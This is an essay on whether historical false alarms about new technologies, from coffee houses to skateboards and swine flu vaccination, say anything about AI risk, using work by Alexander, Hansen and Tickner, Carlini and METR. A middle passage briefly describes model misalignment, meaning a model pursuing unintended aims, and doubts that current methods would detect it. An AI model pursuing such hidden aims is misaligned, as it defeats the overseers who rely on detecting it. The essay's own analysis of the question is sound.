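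The third use of the history is to learn how panics work and check whether the alarm about AI has the same features, which requires no estimate. People can ask whether the predicted harm is specific enough to test, whether the evidence goes beyond striking anecdotes like the girl and her novels, and whether the critics are worried about an injury or about young people's manners. This is close to the archive's stated aim of helping people debate new technologies without falling into a moral panic. A city council taking this approach in 1965 would have tried to find out how many children were riding skateboards, as well as how many had broken an arm.

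## Do past false alarms show that AI is safe?

The most direct challenge to this reasoning came in an argument about coffee. Those who make the comparison argue that Ottoman sultans and Charles II of England acted against coffee houses, people now drink coffee without worry, and the fear of AI will one day look just as silly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared the two fears and Daniel Jeffries has argued for the comparison, according to algon33, a pseudonymous blogger. Jeffries runs an AI company, Kentauros AI, according to Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries*, so he has an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make him wrong.

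### Coffee and halibut

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, can't see why anyone finds the comparison convincing. He parodies it by arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish. He thinks one mistaken worry about coffee has no more bearing on AI than the mistake about halibut does.

He then looks for a sensible argument that people might have in mind. They may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They could instead mean that the world never ends, but nobody expected coffee to end it. The best interpretation he finds is that the coffee story reminds listeners of all the other scares that came to nothing.

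Alexander answers that there are also plenty of cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco, which killed a great many of them, and lead in petrol, which poisoned children. Before anyone can use the scares that came to nothing as a guide, they have to show that people overreact more often than they underreact. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show.

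A harm that nobody warned about isn't evidence against the claim that warnings are usually false, so his counterexamples only count if people ignored a correct warning. Lead in petrol has a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series mostly about hazards where nobody acted on early warnings.

Alexander also admits that his own side argues this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this story, but it has the same form as the coffee story, since it shows only that an expert once wrongly called something impossible. Either story is evidence against absolute certainty, but few people claim to be absolutely certain.

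### What an archive of false alarms can't show

How much people learn from an example depends on how someone found it. Alexander says that if a person looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory in Ukraine mentions that Russia has good tanks, listeners learn almost nothing, because any army is good at something. They would learn a little if the same fact had come up at random.

Pessimists Archive looks for old fears that seem foolish now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people gave 100 warnings about new technologies in the past and that an archive displays 30 false ones. Visitors would see the same 30 clippings whether 90 of the 100 warnings were false or only those 30 were, although the share of true warnings would be 10% in the first case and 70% in the second. A random sample of 30 warnings would contain about 27 false alarms in the first case and 9 in the second. Treating the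 archive as a random sample is an example of selection bias, the error that arises when someone gathers examples in a way that favours one outcome.

Quillette's *The fallacy of techno-optimism* (2019) goes further and calls relying on the past to predict the future "a recipe for getting it wrong". That can't be right, because every forecast relies on the past, including the forecast that AI will keep improving because it has improved so far. The problem with the archive is that it includes only false alarms and leaves out the warnings that proved correct.

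A better defence of the archive starts from a reader's comment on Alexander's essay, collected on Astral Codex Ten, about the habit of quoting ancient complaints about the young. If elders always complain, whatever the young are like, their complaints carry no information and somebody has to take measurements. The same could be true of new technology. If people raise the alarm about nearly all of it, harmless or not, an alarm about AI is weak evidence of danger. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, and both sides still need evidence about AI itself.

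### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner checked a long list of supposed false alarms in health and the environment, though not in computing, for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013. They looked for cases in which a government had regulated something that later proved harmless. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles.

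A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions: a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight, the American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, and the long reluctance to approve irradiated food.

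Their table lists 28 of the other cases as real risks, including acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Another 32 were undecided, and 11 involved no regulation. In the remaining 13, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, or removing one danger would have created another.

Finding 4 false alarms among 88 cases can't show how often warnings in general are false, because the cases came from people complaining about regulation. The definition of a false alarm is also much narrower than the ordinary one. It excludes the scare linking the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism because no government banned the vaccine, even though the scare was false and led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, more than half the list.

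Some of the classifications are open to dispute too, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge. They count monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, though American food regulators regard it as generally safe. They also conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but a check of other people's examples can't support a conclusion that strong. The check does show that people who compile lists of false alarms make a lot of mistakes, since even on the most generous count, a large part of the list didn't belong there.

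### Does AI belong with the skateboard?

Even a reliable figure for all new technologies would be a poor guide to AI if AI differed from most of them in ways that affect how much harm it can do.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* separates inventions that benefited people more or less directly, such as bicycles and washing machines, from those that changed how whole societies produce things and organise themselves. The second kind tended to favour the powerful and to hurt other people before it helped them. The essay puts AI in this second group, with agriculture and industrialisation. These are much more sensible comparisons than toys, but they don't imply that AI will end in disaster, since industrialisation eventually made most people far richer.

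A skateboard mostly hurts the person riding it, but many of the harms from AI would fall on people who never chose to use it. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) gives the examples of tenants wrongly rejected by a landlord's software and people who receive a convincing email from a fake bank.

Skateboards can also do only limited damage. Each board carries one child, so doubling the number of broken arms takes roughly twice as many children. A criminal using AI, by contrast, can send twice as many fraudulent emails just by paying for more computing.

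A city that regretted allowing skateboards could ban them the following month, and one that regretted a ban could lift it, though neither could undo the deaths. People can also correct some AI mistakes, such as a wrongly refused loan. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy, and nobody could reverse the human extinction that some researchers fear.

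Skateboard injuries were also easy to notice, because the child was visibly hurt. Carlini thinks AI errors could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage spread over a few hundred million people. That is a few dollars each, which most victims might never notice.

The last difference is that AI keeps gaining abilities. Skateboards improved too, and the urethane wheel let riders try more dangerous things. But the wheel came about eight years after the 1965 market crash, and riders' bodies still limited what they could do.

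### Right about GPT-2 for the wrong reasons

Carlini, a security researcher, has been on both sides of this argument. In 2019 he went to an OpenAI dinner about the risks of GPT-2, an early language model, to argue on Google's behalf that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now says he was basically right, since GPT-2 harmed no one, but "for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and he had missed the good point other people were making, that later models of the same kind could do harm.

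One could reasonably call the worry about GPT-2 a false alarm, but that would be very little evidence about a model released seven years later. A 1965 news clipping about skateboards is much better evidence about later skateboards.

A weakness in Carlini's reasoning is that safe experience can never count against his warning if a harmless model shows only that the danger lies in the next one. He partly avoids this by tying each harm to a level of ability. In March 2025 he thought that large-scale email fraud would require models not much better than those already available, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment quite a bit better ones. If models passed those levels and the harms did not occur, he would have been wrong.

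How we should read the best recent evidence also depends on this question of ability. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its own systems. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the report, which covers three subjects. One is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that part in October 2026 in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report".

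METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. People who think the alarm is exaggerated can fairly cite this, since METR does not routinely reassure companies. Earlier that year, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

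But METR agreed in October mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So the models were probably safe for much the same reason that GPT-2 was, and that is reassuring only while models' abilities stay limited. METR's finding is evidence against panic about the models of July 2026, but only weak evidence about their successors.

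### Who is giving the warning?

The 1965 warnings about skateboards came from doctors, police officers and city officials, while manufacturers kept making boards. Some of the warnings about AI come from employees of the companies building it. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

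One of Alexander's readers pointed out that many technology panics start with prominent people who know little about the technology, but said this doesn't describe researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped make modern AI possible. The reader thought the closest parallel was the Manhattan Project scientists who warned about the bomb they had built.

Sceptics answer that established companies gain from regulation, because a large firm can afford the cost of following rules more easily than a new one. Another reader suggested that the sensible rule behind the coffee comparison is that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed.

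Distrusting people who profit from their claims is a decent rule for salesmen, but it gives no clear answer about AI warnings. Safety rules might keep out a company's smaller rivals, whereas a limit on the pace of development would probably bind the leading companies first, so employees who own shares could gain or lose. The people playing down the danger have interests too. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some regulated companies recruited scientists to cast doubt on risks, whether or not the risks were real. An insider's warning is a good reason to look at the insider's evidence, but a signature on a letter is no substitute for that evidence.

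### When is an unlikely warning worth acting on?

A warning can be worth acting on even if most warnings are false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning has a 5% chance of being true and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent the harm completely. The precaution is worth buying if the possible loss is more than 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. It would save only 1 on average if the possible loss were 20, but 50 if it were 1,000.

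In both cases the warning is false 19 times out of 20, so someone who takes the precaution will usually look foolish afterwards. Past false alarms about toys are therefore not enough to decide what to do about a danger hundreds of times larger.

Past false alarms are still relevant to the risk from AI. If good historical evidence lowered the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 5% to 0.5%, a precaution that always worked would prevent an expected loss of only 5. The result would be the same if the chance stayed at 5% but the precaution worked one time in ten. People who want to slow AI down have to show both that the danger is real and that their proposal would work.

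An obvious objection to multiplying the chance of a disaster by its size is that this could justify banning anything, as long as someone imagines a large enough loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion comes to an average loss of 1,000, the same as a certain loss of 1,000. Alexander concedes that multiplying tiny chances by huge disasters leads to trouble, and that nobody has a good theory of where the trouble begins. A 5% chance isn't tiny, but that estimate needs support from evidence about AI, and the size of the imagined disaster isn't evidence for it.

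Precautions can also do harm. Cambridge Network reports that critics call precaution a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death, and one of Jeffries's articles is titled "Technophobia has a body count". The swine flu campaign shows they have a point. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, so President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

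About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of the cases were fatal. The disease was much more common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate everyone may have been reasonable anyway, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. That seems right and fits the arithmetic. But there was an option between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, though others thought distribution would then take too long. People who argue about AI as if the only options were to ban it or do nothing similarly leave out most of the possible policies.

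### Were the old alarms false?

The argument from history also assumes that the famous old fears were mistaken, but some of them weren't. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), algon33 goes through the usual examples and points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people value memorisation less, and coffee houses did become breeding grounds for revolution.

Coffee is the most awkward example for people who cite past scares against AI warnings, because kings had good reason to worry about coffee houses, even if everyone else rightly liked them. In the Pessimists Archive podcast episode on coffee, Feifer wonders why so many sultans and monarchs turned against it. They did so largely because they feared their own subjects. Janissaries, soldiers known to spend time in cafes, had killed the brother and uncle of Sultan Murad IV, as Rotondi recounts, and later sultans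 kept issuing bans to stop dissidents from meeting. Alexander adds that organising in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

The essay overstates its case in places. It claims, without any data, that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It also concedes that the doomers got many details wrong and that the benefits were usually larger than the harms. A warning that predicts the ruin of society is still a false alarm if the result is a few thousand unemployed weavers, even though the weavers were harmed.

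The spread of a technology does not show that its critics were wrong. Cigarettes, for example, spread despite being harmful. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes the monk and scribe de Strata, who attacked printing partly because he feared for his livelihood, and notes that such complaints have mostly failed to stop new media from spreading. That is a good reason to expect AI to spread, but it doesn't settle whether AI will do harm.

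Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Alexander's readers mentioned the ozone layer and the Y2K bug, a fault that stopped many computers from handling dates after 1999. People spent a great deal to fix both problems, the worst didn't happen, and others now cite both as false alarms by experts. The ozone layer is on Hansen and Tickner's list for much the same reason, because a book had dismissed a danger that they classed as real.

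This defence can excuse too much, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. We can check such claims by looking at people who took no precautions. One reader had expected serious damage from Y2K because he estimated that about half of small businesses had done nothing about it, and he was surprised when most of them were fine. Another suggested that their software suppliers might have fixed the fault for them. So the Y2K warning was probably right about the fault but too pessimistic about the consequences. Checking the skateboard bans in the same way would require comparing children's deaths in cities with and without them, but those figures don't seem to exist.

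### Which version of the argument survives?

Past false alarms do not show that fear of AI will also prove wrong. People who argue that they do cite a list of supposed false alarms, but the list would look the same even if most warnings were true, and some of the warnings on it were true.

The base-rate version of the argument only gives a reason to start out doubtful about warnings of AI danger. Nobody has a trustworthy rate of correct warnings to apply to AI, and a low rate wouldn't be enough to decide what to do when the possible loss is very large.

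Learning how panics work is the most defensible use of this history, because it doesn't require counting false alarms or believing that AI resembles coffee or a skateboard. It helps people notice bad arguments for being afraid, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to fear, since people sometimes panic about things that really are dangerous.
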